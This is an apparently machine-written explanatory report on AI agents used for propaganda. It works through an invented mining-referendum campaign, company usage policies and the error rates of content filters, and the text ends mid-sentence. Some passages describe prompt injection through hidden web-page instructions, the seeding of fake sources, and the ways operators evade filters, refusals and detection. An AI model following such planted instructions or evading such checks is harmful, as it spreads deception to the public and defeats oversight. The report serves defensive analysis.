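# Preventing the Misuse of AI Agents for Misinformation and Propaganda: Safeguards and Their Limits

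## How AI agents serve propaganda, and where a deployer can intervene

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, code, files or a posting interface. Businesses use agents to answer customers, write software and run marketing. Someone with a political cause can use the same abilities for propaganda, by having an agent plan a campaign, write its material, build its fake news outlets and run its accounts.

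Three parties have some power to stop AI agents from being used for propaganda. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts the agent into service, and may be the developer itself or a business that builds on another company's model. The social platform hosts the accounts that spread the material. How much each can prevent, and how much legitimate political speech suffers as a result, depends a good deal on what they are trying to stop.

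### Misinformation, propaganda and influence operations

Misinformation means false or misleading claims. Disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* also considers harm and adds the category of mal-information, which is genuine information shared to do damage, often by making private material public.

Propaganda is material that advances a political cause by selective, loaded or deceptive means, and it can consist entirely of true statements. Suppose burglaries in a town have fallen by a quarter in four years, but rose from 20 in April to 30 in May. An opposition leaflet saying that burglaries are "up 50 per cent in a month under this mayor" contains nothing false. It is also ordinary electioneering, provided the leaflet names the party behind it.

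If two hundred invented residents post the same sentence, it becomes part of an influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. Investigators use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for accounts that work together while posing as unconnected people. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein et al., 2023) defines influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to influence an audience's opinions, and deliberately leaves out whether the message is true. The definition in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) also depends on hidden identities or intentions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which operators "typically" conceal their part but need not. Under any of these definitions, the burglary post can be part of an influence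 operation, yet a safeguard that checks for false statements will pass it. A safeguard that checks for concealment needs information about who is posting, which the sentence itself does not provide.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

A chatbot writes a post on request and leaves the rest to a person. In the opinion piece *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move*, Mako (2026) writes that an agent, by contrast, is given an objective and then works out the steps, uses outside tools, checks its progress and changes course.

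Tools matter most, since an agent that can operate a browser can open an account and publish through it, while a chatbot can only supply the words. Persistent memory lets the agent keep a persona's biography or a campaign's talking points from one session to the next. Anthropic found operators who reused files of doctrine across hundreds of sessions and maintained shared files of approved sources and evasion rules. The day's request can then be as bland as "write this morning's items", because the political purpose is in a file. A filter has a chance of detecting that purpose only if it checks everything the model receives, not just the request. Agents can also run on a schedule, with a program calling the model in fixed batches and nobody at the keyboard. One operator can run hundreds of accounts in parallel, each with its own history and tone.

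*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared aim in varying voices, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little supervision and can work across platforms. Much of its discussion of the effects of swarms is explicitly projection.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, describe four levels of AI autonomy in influence operations. At the lowest level, people use AI to write and translate. At the second, people direct sets of personas. At the third, agents adjust messages and targets with less supervision, and at the highest, swarms revise their own intermediate goals. In October 2026, Schroeder and colleagues saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms at scale, and expected mixed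 operations of people and machines to come first. A month earlier, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) had reported in The New York Times, in *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that agents handled every stage of some crude campaigns. Both accounts can be right, since agents can run every stage of a campaign without choosing its aims.

### The layers of defence

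A usage policy sets out what people may and may not use a model or product for. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Either the developer or the deployer can run filters, which are separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs. The deployer can limit an agent's tools and publishing, for instance by giving it no way to open accounts. Provenance marks (watermarks, signed metadata or visible labels) show later readers that AI made the material. Investigators at any of the companies involved can monitor accounts for patterns across many sessions or profiles that no single message would show.

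Goldstein and colleagues sorted possible interventions by the stage they target: model construction, model access, content dissemination, and belief formation. A deployer has the most influence over access, some over dissemination, and very little over what readers come to believe.

### One campaign, stage by stage

Analysts divide campaigns into stages in different ways. The Lithuanian group Debunk.org explains in *Disinformation Analysis and Risk Management (DISARM)* that the DISARM framework has four phases: plan, prepare, execute and assess. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) uses a chain of ten links, on the principle that breaking any one can disrupt at least part of an operation. Six stages are enough for an invented case.

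A mining company wants a province to vote yes in a referendum on a lithium mine, and wants to keep its name out of the campaign. It hires a consultancy as the actor, the party that runs the operation. The consultancy subscribes to a marketing agent from a small software business, the deployer, which built the agent on a large developer's model.

The consultant starts with planning and asks for eight weeks of themes, dates and local grievances. The developer's trained refusal or an input filter at either company can act here if the request reveals the deception, as "Nobody must find out who is paying" would. A request for a plan to win a referendum would not, because honest campaigns send the same request, and refusing them all would deprive those campaigns of a useful tool. The platform can't act yet because nothing has been posted. Acting early is attractive because, as Anthropic points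 out, an AI company may observe an operation while it is being built, whereas a social media site usually encounters it once its content is circulating.

To choose targets, the agent next sorts districts by unemployment, turnout and worry about water, using census tables, the electoral roll and posts from local groups. The deployer is best placed to intervene at this stage because it decides which data and tools a marketing agent can access. For example, it could block voter files. The platform can restrict the bulk collection of its users' posts. But parties and charities also sort districts this way, so a blanket ban would affect them too.

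The agent then drafts each argument forty times, each time as a different person, such as a nurse or a retired miner. Nearly every statement about the mine is true, including that it will bring 600 jobs and that young people have been leaving the province for a decade. A check for falsehoods about the mine would therefore find almost nothing, but an output filter run by the developer or the deployer might catch the invented speakers, especially when one session produces forty of them. Either company could also attach a provenance mark at this stage, though the mark helps only if it survives copying and someone later looks for it.

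The forty voices need names, portraits, email addresses and phone numbers. The agent also sets up a fake local newspaper, "The Valley Observer", by registering a domain and filling the site with rewritten news. If the deployer has given the agent no way to open accounts or buy domains, people have to do this work, more slowly and at greater cost. The platform can test new accounts when they sign up. Companies outside the three main parties, such as email providers and web hosts, can also intervene. Nimmo and Hutchins give the hypothetical example of an operation that combines an unusual email provider with computer-generated profile pictures. Investigators who can detect that combination may be able to remove further fake accounts before they post anything.

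When posting begins, the agent publishes at irregular times and answers critics. The deployer can cap the volume, add a label or require a person to approve each post. The approver would naturally be the consultant, who wants the posts published, so approval guards against the agent's mistakes but does little about a customer with bad intentions, unless the deployer pays its own staff to review the posts. The platform is now best placed to detect the operation, because it has log-in records and can compare behaviour across all the accounts. Even so, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues note that detection generally relies on accounts behaving too much alike to be independent, and agents that vary their wording and timing weaken that signal. As for the developer, Anthropic states that its visibility ends once an operation is live. That seems slightly too strong for an agent that composes its replies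 on the spot, since every reply still passes through the model and the developer loses sight only of the audience.

Last, the agent measures the response to its posts by counting likes and replies, then drops the arguments that get little response and writes more of those that spread. The platform controls access to these figures and can discount engagement from fake accounts when it ranks posts. The deployer could refuse to connect the agent to the figures, but almost every honest marketing customer wants that connection. Propaganda can also succeed without persuading anyone. Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, introduce research on Russian operations that try to influence what people talk about and rarely try to change what they believe. A month of argument over whether the mine's opponents take foreign money would help the company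 even if nobody changed their mind about the mine.

No single party sees the whole of this campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that actors combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and may use different AI models at different points. If one model refuses to help plan the campaign, the consultancy may switch to another company's model, and that company will not know about the refusal unless someone shares it. Describing the campaign as a chain therefore somewhat overstates what defenders can achieve by breaking one link. Nimmo and Hutchins describe the links as modular, with some operations skipping several, and an actor can often replace a broken link with manual work. The law divides responsibility in a similar way. According to Mako, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to reduce systemic risks, and its AI Act requires transparency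 about generated output but does not treat coordinated agents as a separate category.

### Three routes to misuse

In the mining campaign, a user uses someone else's agent for propaganda. The developer, deployer and platform all have reason to stop the user, and every layer of defence can in principle apply.

If the deployer built the agent for propaganda, safeguards that depend on the deployer are useless, because the person who would set the limits is the person they are meant to restrain. The model's developer can still filter requests and close the account if the agent runs on the developer's servers, but not if it uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. According to US officials, the operators had turned off the usual safeguards in most of the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues reported. That leaves the platform and whoever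 supplies the hosting and phone numbers to intervene.

An outsider can also corrupt an agent whose user and deployer both mean well. One method is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. For example, a web page opened by a newsroom's research agent might contain invisible instructions to cite The Valley Observer as an independent source. Another method is to plant false sources. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", the practice of flooding the web with fabricated material so that language models absorb it in training. False sources can also enter an answer through an ordinary web search, without any retraining. *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeating falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video. Training a model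 to refuse propaganda requests does little here, since the user has asked for nothing improper. The developer's choice of training data and the deployer's choice of sources matter more.

### The Breakout Scale

Despite all this effort, an operation may reach nobody. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed a way to rate operations while they are still running, when investigators seldom know what the operator wanted and have no practical way to measure changes in the audience's views. The scale therefore rates operations by their spread. An investigator identifies the insertion point, where the operator planted the material, and then looks for breakouts, when the material spreads organically into a new community.

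| Category | How far the material has spread | The mine campaign at that point |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Posts circulate in a single group of mine supporters |
| Two | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms with no breakout | The posts sit on three platforms, where only the campaign's own accounts share them |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Real residents repost the jobs claim in unrelated groups on all three |
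| Four | Mainstream media | A regional newspaper quotes the invented nurse |
| Five | Celebrities or other high-profile figures | A well-known singer shares an Observer article |
| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | The government rewrites the mine's permit because of the campaign |

An operation can move down the scale as well as up. Hostile coverage can count as a breakout, since an article that attacks a fake account still introduces it to new readers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI rate the operations they disrupt on this scale, which makes their reports easier to compare. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that the scale works for campaigns that seek to go viral but falls short for those that depend on relationships, on joining a community or on private conversations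 with an AI. An agent that spent two months befriending thirty undecided voters would barely register on it, but might matter more in a close referendum than a popular post.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

A usage policy lists what a company has committed to forbid and allow, but doesn't show how its product behaves. Filter evaluations measure how much prohibited material a filter catches and how often it wrongly flags legitimate use. Theoretical arguments address what even a very good filter couldn't determine by inspecting content. Researchers run controlled tests, some in conversation and some in simulated campaigns with tools, to find out how a model or agent responds to a determined user, but they choose the tasks themselves, and real actors may choose others. Company case reports describe real actors and their workarounds, but only those the company caught and chose to publish.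 Experiments on people provide evidence on whether campaigns with more and better AI-generated material actually move public opinion. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats that question as still open.

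## What usage policies forbid and allow

AI companies' published policies broadly agree about deception, and most of their differences concern open political persuasion in bulk. For example, a political party can use Anthropic's models, but not OpenAI's, to email 10,000 voters under its own name with a note that AI wrote the text. Both companies forbid the party to use their models to invent 200 residents who agree with it.

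### The companies' current rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, address the subject mainly in two lines of a long list. One forbids "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", and the other political campaigning, lobbying, election interference, and "demobilization" (discouraging people from taking part). The word misinformation doesn't appear, so a false claim about a rival's tax plan breaks the rules only if it amounts to deceit or forms part of campaigning or interference.

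Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is much more detailed. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page that tracks changes to the text, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. The policy's section on disinformation bans misleading claims about people, events and laws, along with conspiratorial narratives aimed at a particular group. A section on deceptive campaigns bans fake personas and media outlets, hidden sponsorship, and networks of websites that pose as independent of each other. It also bans publishing such sites to corrupt the answers of search engines and AI systems, and building or selling tools for any of these activities, which would apply to a deployer whose product is propaganda. A third section, on democratic processes, bans false information about candidates and voting, and mass messages to voters that conceal their artificial origin, but it does not stop a party from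 campaigning openly.

*How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares the policies of the other large developers. As of June, Google's elections page pointed to rules for search, advertising and YouTube, but had no information on how Google prevents people from making deceptive material with Gemini, its AI model. Google may well have such rules elsewhere. Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama, its open-weight model, prohibits the "creation or promotion of disinformation", but its 2026 elections statement contained no information about safeguards for Llama. Bernard found no clear elections policy at xAI, and cites a San Francisco Standard report that its AI will readily endorse candidates.

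OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, and Anthropic can adjust its restrictions in contracts with some government customers. Governments also run influence operations, and neither company states in its policy whether such an exception could cover one.

### What an enforcer has to prove

Some of these rules concern content, some concern conduct and some concern scale, and they demand quite different evidence.

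To enforce a ban on false voting information, a company has to show that a statement is false. This is easy for an election date, because the electoral authority publishes it. But Anthropic also bans misleading information about parties and policies. To enforce that ban, it would have to decide, for example, whether an opposition party's leaflet about burglary is misleading even though its figures are correct, which would bring it close to acting as a referee in the election. Disinformation usually implies an intent to deceive, yet the disinformation section of Anthropic's policy also bans false health and science information without mentioning intent. Someone who promotes a false cure would therefore break the rule even if they sincerely believed in it.

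Rules about conduct apply whether or not the message is true. To show that someone broke Anthropic's rule on hidden sponsorship, an enforcer must establish who is behind the material, that they misrepresented or intentionally concealed their role, and that they meant to influence the public or a decision-maker. A post contains almost none of that information. Sometimes the actor's requests to the model reveal it, such as a request for forty portraits of people who don't exist. Otherwise investigators have to find evidence outside the model. OpenAI's inquiry into a Russian campaign in August 2026 began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website of copied and misattributed academic work.

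Conduct rules can also restrict people who have good reasons to hide their identity. A dissident might invent a persona, with a job and a home town, to criticise a government that jails its critics. This misleads readers about who is speaking, and Anthropic's wording has no exception for it.

A limit on scale is the easiest to enforce because the company doesn't have to determine whether the material is true or who is behind it. It has to show that the material, for example, supports or opposes a candidate, and that the customer produced or sent a lot of it. Most of this evidence is in the company's own logs, provided the customer uses only one account. But an honest customer and a covert operation can look the same by this measure, and someone still has to decide where to set the limit.

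### OpenAI's ban on "political campaigning"

OpenAI's formal policy forbids political campaigning. Read alone, it would stop a council candidate from asking ChatGPT for help with a campaign speech. But OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) objects more narrowly to creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and says campaigns should be able to use the company's tools for planning, everyday writing and translation. Bernard pointed out this contrast in June.

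OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as scaled campaign messaging. Writing a campaign speech falls outside that definition, and the article expressly allows help with remarks that a person will deliver. A post on the company's developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes a similar earlier explanation from Kim Malfacini of OpenAI's trust and safety team, who told The New York Times that campaigns could use the tools and "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here".

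Some of the gap remains because OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled". A volunteer who wants one post for a village Facebook page is probably safe, but one who wants thirty can't tell whether that is allowed. The help article is also stricter in places than a campaign would expect from the election statement. It forbids messages tailored to groups of voters, even if a person reviews them before they go out, and it forbids using the model to decide which voter should receive which message. Lobbying is still banned, but the article doesn't define it, so a charity drafting a letter to a minister has to guess whether the letter counts.

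The definition is also limited to candidates, parties and ballot measures. A thousand openly signed messages in favour of a lithium mine would therefore count as campaigning once the province had called a referendum on the mine, but not the month before. OpenAI could perhaps treat the earlier messages as lobbying.

### What the companies tell their models about persuasion

Usage policies apply to customers, while OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how the models themselves should behave. Much of the published guidance on politics is about models trying to change the minds of the people they talk to, but propaganda mostly involves models helping those people change the minds of others.

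OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) told models to "inform, not influence", even if a user said the Earth was flat, in which case the model should reassure them that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. The current version came out on 29 October 2026 with OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, and one of its five core values is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model undermines that agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI's election statement similarly says that ChatGPT should be objective by default and shouldn't hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user.

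The main rule on helping users influence others is a red line in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which commits the company to not letting anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. An earlier version had a more specific rule, which Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as a ban on facilitating the targeted manipulation of political views. Mowshowitz reports that the red lines did not change in October 2026. He also found a new instruction not to get around a prohibition by delegating, which matters for an agent that can have another agent create accounts.

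A lot depends on what counts as "manipulation". Most people would call a signed leaflet of true but selective figures persuasion and the use of forty invented nurses manipulation, but a model has to judge the cases in between. It may also fail to follow its instructions. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 followed the company's Spec less well on avoiding political manipulation than it did on average.

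Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) says that Claude's constitution contains the principle of giving different political viewpoints "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor", with the stated aim of helping people reach their own conclusions. The principle still allows Claude to write a one-sided leaflet. Anthropic counts creating campaign content among the legitimate requests in its tests, and a model can write leaflets for both parties and remain even-handed if it does so equally well for each.

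### How broad a ban should be

Anthropic and OpenAI both started with strict rules on political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) described a ban on both, and later that year Anthropic (2024) explained that users could not promote any specific candidate, party or issue. In its plans for the 2024 elections, OpenAI refused to let people build campaigning and lobbying applications until it knew more about how well its tools could persuade individuals. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* reports that Anthropic has since replaced its blanket prohibitions with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. The change took effect in September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025).

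The best argument for a broad ban is that intent is hidden. The mining consultancy's requests look much like an honest campaign's. If the company that runs the model has to prove deception first, it may have nothing to act on until the posts are out and the vote is close. A limit on scale lets it act on the volume it sees in its logs. This would also explain why OpenAI doesn't accept human review as an excuse for tailored messages, since the reviewer may be the propagandist. Honest campaigns can still use AI for speeches, research and paperwork. They lose only mass production, which covert operations need most. OpenAI adds that its limits give the public and governments more time to adapt.

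Critics, including free-expression groups, reply that a broad ban mainly restrains the people who obey it. A consultancy that already lies about its client will also lie about its purpose, or download an open-weight model. The tenants' association that wanted 500 versions of a letter about a rent-control ballot will read the policy and give up. A rich party can hire copywriters instead, so the ban hurts small campaigns most. OpenAI itself says AI can widen civic participation across languages and levels of education, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses the freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions".

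Satirists and journalists also risk being blocked, mostly by cautious deployers. Satirists invent quotes for politicians, and reporters who investigate propaganda have to quote and translate it. A small business has good reason to block anything political if it could lose access to a model for breaking a vaguely worded rule. Anthropic is now reviewing how its models handle free expression, including political conversations, with The Future of Free Speech (a think tank at Vanderbilt University) and two other organisations.

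Anthropic's approach seems better for text that a customer will publish under its own name. The argument from hidden intent is much stronger for agents that can post, send and reply by themselves, because misjudging a customer could lead to thousands of messages before anyone notices. Even for these agents, the benefit of a broad ban depends on how many covert actors it stops, which can't be determined from the text of a policy.

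### Five requests to one agent

Anthropic makes its customers responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, so the small software business whose marketing agent the mining consultancy hired needs rules of its own. A word like "deceit" is too vague to guide an agent that is about to publish something. The business can write more precise rules by asking who will appear to be speaking and where the text will go.

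| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | The business's own rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A speech for a council candidate who opposes the mine | Allows it, as remarks for a person to deliver | Allows it | Write it, and ask for a source for each figure |
| Fifty posts in the voices of invented citizens | Forbids it as astroturfing (faked grassroots support) | Forbids it as the use of fake personas | Refuse, whichever side is asking |
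| A satirical article in which the mine's chairman offers to bottle the wastewater | Has no specific rule on satire, but forbids deceit and impersonation | Allows clearly disclosed satire | Write it, with a satire label that stays on when the agent publishes |
| A translation of a state-media article with its source removed | Forbids it if it amounts to deceit | Forbids it if the aim is to mislead readers about its origin | Translate it, but publish it only with the source named |
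| A rebuttal of a rumour that polling stations close at five | Allows it, but not automated replies on behalf of a campaign | Allows it if the rebuttal is accurate | Write it, with a link to the electoral authority |

The candidate might then ask the agent to turn the speech into emails tailored to six districts. OpenAI forbids this, but Anthropic allows it as long as the emails don't mislead anyone or conceal that AI wrote them. A business that switches between the two companies' models to save money has to either apply the stricter rule to everything or send campaign work to only one company's models.

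A novelist might have a good reason to want fifty invented citizens, and Anthropic's usage policy exempts clearly disclosed fiction. The business could still refuse such requests because it sells marketing and its agent is connected to social media accounts, and refusing would turn away very few novelists.

The translation is the hardest of the five because the wording of the request doesn't reveal its purpose. A bank analyst who wants plain text for an internal memo does no harm by dropping the source. Someone filling a fake local newspaper might send the same request and get the same output. The business therefore does better to apply its rule to the publishing tool than to the translation.

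The rebuttal has to repeat the rumour to deny it, so a crude check for false claims might block it. But the mining company could also describe a true report of a leak as a rumour, so the business should ask for evidence against the claim rather than take the customer's word that it is false.

### Rules without detection

Usage policies tell honest customers what is allowed and give a company grounds for closing an account, but someone still has to notice violations. After OpenAI announced its restrictions for the 2024 elections, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT subscription to generate personalised campaign ads for the US election in about five minutes, and concluded that OpenAI did not appear to be enforcing its policies. The experiment was too brief to show whether OpenAI would have caught a customer who did this for months, but it does show that the restrictions alone did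 not stop the model from writing the ads. Anthropic also prohibited deceptive campaigns throughout the eight months to August 2026, and its investigators still found influence operations using Claude.

The mining consultancy could agree to every policy described here and carry on until a filter or an investigator caught it. If its agent ran on a downloaded copy of Llama, Meta's ban on disinformation would still apply, but Meta would have no logs to check for violations.

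## How input and output filters work, and how often they err

A filter scores each text for each kind of harm on its list, and the deployer sets the score that triggers a response. Filters make many mistakes with ordinary harmful content. Propaganda is a more basic problem because the standard filters from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have no category for it.

### From a text to a decision

Suppose the mining company's consultant asks the marketing agent for a post telling a hostile district that polling stations close at five, when they close at eight. An input filter scores this request before the agent acts on it. Llama Guard, a filter that anyone can download, is a language model trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" and to name the category of harm. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* defines the score as the probability the model gives to "unsafe" at the start of its answer. If the score is 0.83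 and the deployer has set the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags the request.

Once a filter flags text, the deployer's software can block the request, warn the customer, pass the text to a slower, more thorough model, or hold it for human review. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free filter, also suggests intervening with accounts that submit flagged content. It advises against automatically blocking content based on a score, and notes that a reply refusing a harmful request can be flagged just because it discusses the harm.

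If the request passes the input filter, an output filter scores the model's response. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which covers Meta's newer filter, explains that filtering the input stops a bad request before the model responds, while filtering the output gives the model a chance to answer it safely. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering prevented more violations but also caused more refusals. The difference matters to a reporter who asks about the polling-station rumour, because an input filter may flag the rumour in the question, while an output filter would score the model's correction.

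Agents complicate this a little because an agent may send its post straight to a publishing tool instead of giving it as a reply. OpenAI's filter covers the text that an agent passes to its tools and the text that comes back, but not the tools' names and descriptions. If the model streams its output, the scores come only once the whole text is finished, so the deployer has to hold the post until then. *Qwen3Guard*, a family of filters from the Chinese company Alibaba, includes a version that checks text piece by piece as the model generates it, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). Tool use also seems to produce more false alarms. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of harmless English replies, but about 18% of harmless replies involving tools.

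Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* shows how a threshold determines what gets blocked. In its example, a user asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark, and the system's instructions are to be as mean as possible. The filter gives the reply a harassment score of 0.72, which counts as "medium", and blocks it because the example uses the strictest setting. A setting that blocked only "high" scores would have allowed it. Google Cloud's filters score severity separately from probability, since a text with a low probability of being harmful could still be severely harmful.

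Microsoft sets its thresholds by severity alone. Its "low" setting blocks the most, because it flags everything from mildly harmful content upwards, yet the documentation labels it "least restrictive". That looks like a mistake, but a deployer who chose the setting for its label would get the strictest filtering instead of the lightest.

### Trained classifiers, written policies and probes

To build a traditional filter, people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe and train a classifier to tell them apart. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is never given the policy the labellers applied and has to infer it from their decisions. Such a classifier is fast and cheap to run, but changing the policy means retraining it. This is awkward in politics, where new issues, such as a provincial referendum on a mine, can arise after the texts have been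 labelled.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models take a written policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies to the text, and return a label. The small software business that runs the marketing agent could write a rule against posts by invented residents and start enforcing it the same day. IBM's Granite Guardian works similarly, and *GraniteGuardian*, the documentation for a software wrapper around it, says that users can supply any criterion in ordinary language.

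This flexibility takes a lot of computing. In some recent launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning of this kind. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once, and the larger one labelled 46.3% of texts correctly under all of them. The test is harsh, because one mistake under any policy counts as a failure, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 Thinking model scored only 43.2%. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than models that read a policy. For biology and self-harm, it uses a quick classifier to pick out possible cases and a reasoning model to review them.

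A filter can also monitor a model's internal activity. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers as it works, and a probe is a small classifier trained to detect patterns in those numbers, such as ones that tend to accompany requests for deception. Probes require little extra computation because the model has already produced the numbers. But only someone who runs the model can attach a probe, so a business that merely buys access can't use this method. A probe might detect deception that the wording only hints at, but not a purpose that nothing in the model's input reveals.

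### Which filters cover misinformation at all

The table lists the nearest category in each of the main tools. Its sources are the documentation already mentioned, Google's *Safety settings*, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3 Overview* (2025), the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) and *Granite Guardian* (2025).

| Filter | Nearest category | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | None among its 13 categories | None for misinformation |
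| Google's Gemini filters | None among the five that deployers can adjust | None for misinformation |
| Microsoft's filters | None among its four harm categories | None for misinformation |
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 4 | "Elections" (false information about voting) and "Defamation" | Averages across categories |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" | Overall scores only |
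| Alibaba's Qwen3Guard | "Politically Sensitive Topics" | Overall scores, and how well it sorts unsafe texts into categories |
| IBM's Granite Guardian | None in its main list of risks, but deployers can write their own | Depends on the criterion |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the deployer's policy covers | None for misinformation |

None of these tools has a ready-made category for influence operations, though NVIDIA's "Manipulation" and "Fraud/Deception" categories overlap with them. Deployers can fill some of the gaps themselves, for example by training custom categories, as Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describes. A business that did this would need examples of both propaganda and honest campaigning, and would have to measure its own error rates.

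An older Google guide listed a filter category called "Civic integrity", defined as "Election-related queries", which Google's published code now marks as deprecated. Its loss may not matter much, because a filter for election-related queries would catch voters looking for a polling station as readily as people spreading lies about one. The remaining adjustable filters are off by default on current Gemini models, because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses.

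Llama Guard's elections category is narrower and more useful, covering factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes, including the time, place and manner of voting. It would cover the post about polling stations closing at five, but not forty invented nurses making true statements about jobs at the mine. Meta warns that even for voting information, the filter may need up-to-date facts that it lacks, and recommends more complex systems wherever election content is a serious concern. Meta also acknowledges that attackers may be able to bypass the filter.

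Companies also have filters that they don't sell. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for breaches of its election rules and says the classifiers let it focus on real misuse without hindering ordinary conversations. It did not publish their precision or recall with that statement, so outsiders can't tell how many honest campaigners they flag.

### What the published error rates mean

Recall is the share of prohibited texts that a filter catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Many papers also report the F1 score, which *TRACE* (2026) defines as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and which is high only when both are high. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports recall together with the false-positive rate, because a filter can achieve high recall by flagging too many harmless texts.

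Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 had 94.7% precision, 93.1% recall and a false-positive rate of 4.0% on English replies. But when Meta compared it with Llama Guard 4 on another in-house test, the reported differences imply that Llama Guard 3 caught only about 65% of the prohibited English texts and wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 69% and wrongly flagged 11%, and it caught 43% of prohibited texts in seven other languages. The second test gave every category equal weight, so difficult categories may have counted for more. Llama Guard 3's measured performance depends heavily on what Meta tested it on, and neither set of figures gives separate results for elections.

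The best independent evidence on how well filters catch requests for misinformation comes from Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*. They collected claims that fact-checkers had debunked in eight parts of the world, turned them into requests for articles, and adapted the requests to 195 countries and eight languages. The first two versions of Meta's filter, Llama Guard, flagged 4.2% and 6.1% of the English requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6%, mainly because Meta had added a category for defamation. It flagged only 9.1% of the requests in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

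Many of the requests that Llama Guard 3 missed don't fit any of its categories. One asked for an article about full-time jobs falling throughout the Biden administration, which defames nobody and has nothing to do with voting procedures. Calling that an error is a little unfair, since nobody trained the filter to catch it, but a deployer who relied on Llama Guard to stop misinformation would still have let the request through. The highest flagging rate, 50.3%, was in Urdu, which Meta doesn't list as a supported language. Khan and colleagues report no matching test on true claims, so Llama Guard 3 may flag more of everything in Urdu.

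*Bielik Guard* (2026) tested several filters on Polish text, with human raters judging each flagged text by the filter's own definitions. A small version of Llama Guard 3 had a precision of 7.82%, so more than nine in ten of its flags were wrong under those definitions.

False alarms can also involve mostly political speech. *TWGuard* (2026) examined 21 harmless Taiwanese prompts that Qwen3Guard had flagged in its strict mode, and 18 of them involved politics. One asked the model to play the president of Taiwan and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine and what it meant for relations with China. The sample is small and comes from one place, but it shows how a filter can flag a subject as dangerous even though people there discuss it every day.

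### Why most alerts about a rare problem are wrong

Published tests usually contain a lot of harmful material. Based on Llama Guard 3's figures, a little over 40% of the English replies in Meta's first test must have been harmful. Influence operations are much rarer in real traffic, so filters' results there are very different.

Suppose a company handles 10 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 belongs to an influence operation. That makes 1,000 conversations to find among 9,999,000 harmless ones. A filter that catches 95% of the first group and wrongly flags 1% of the second sounds very good. It produces:

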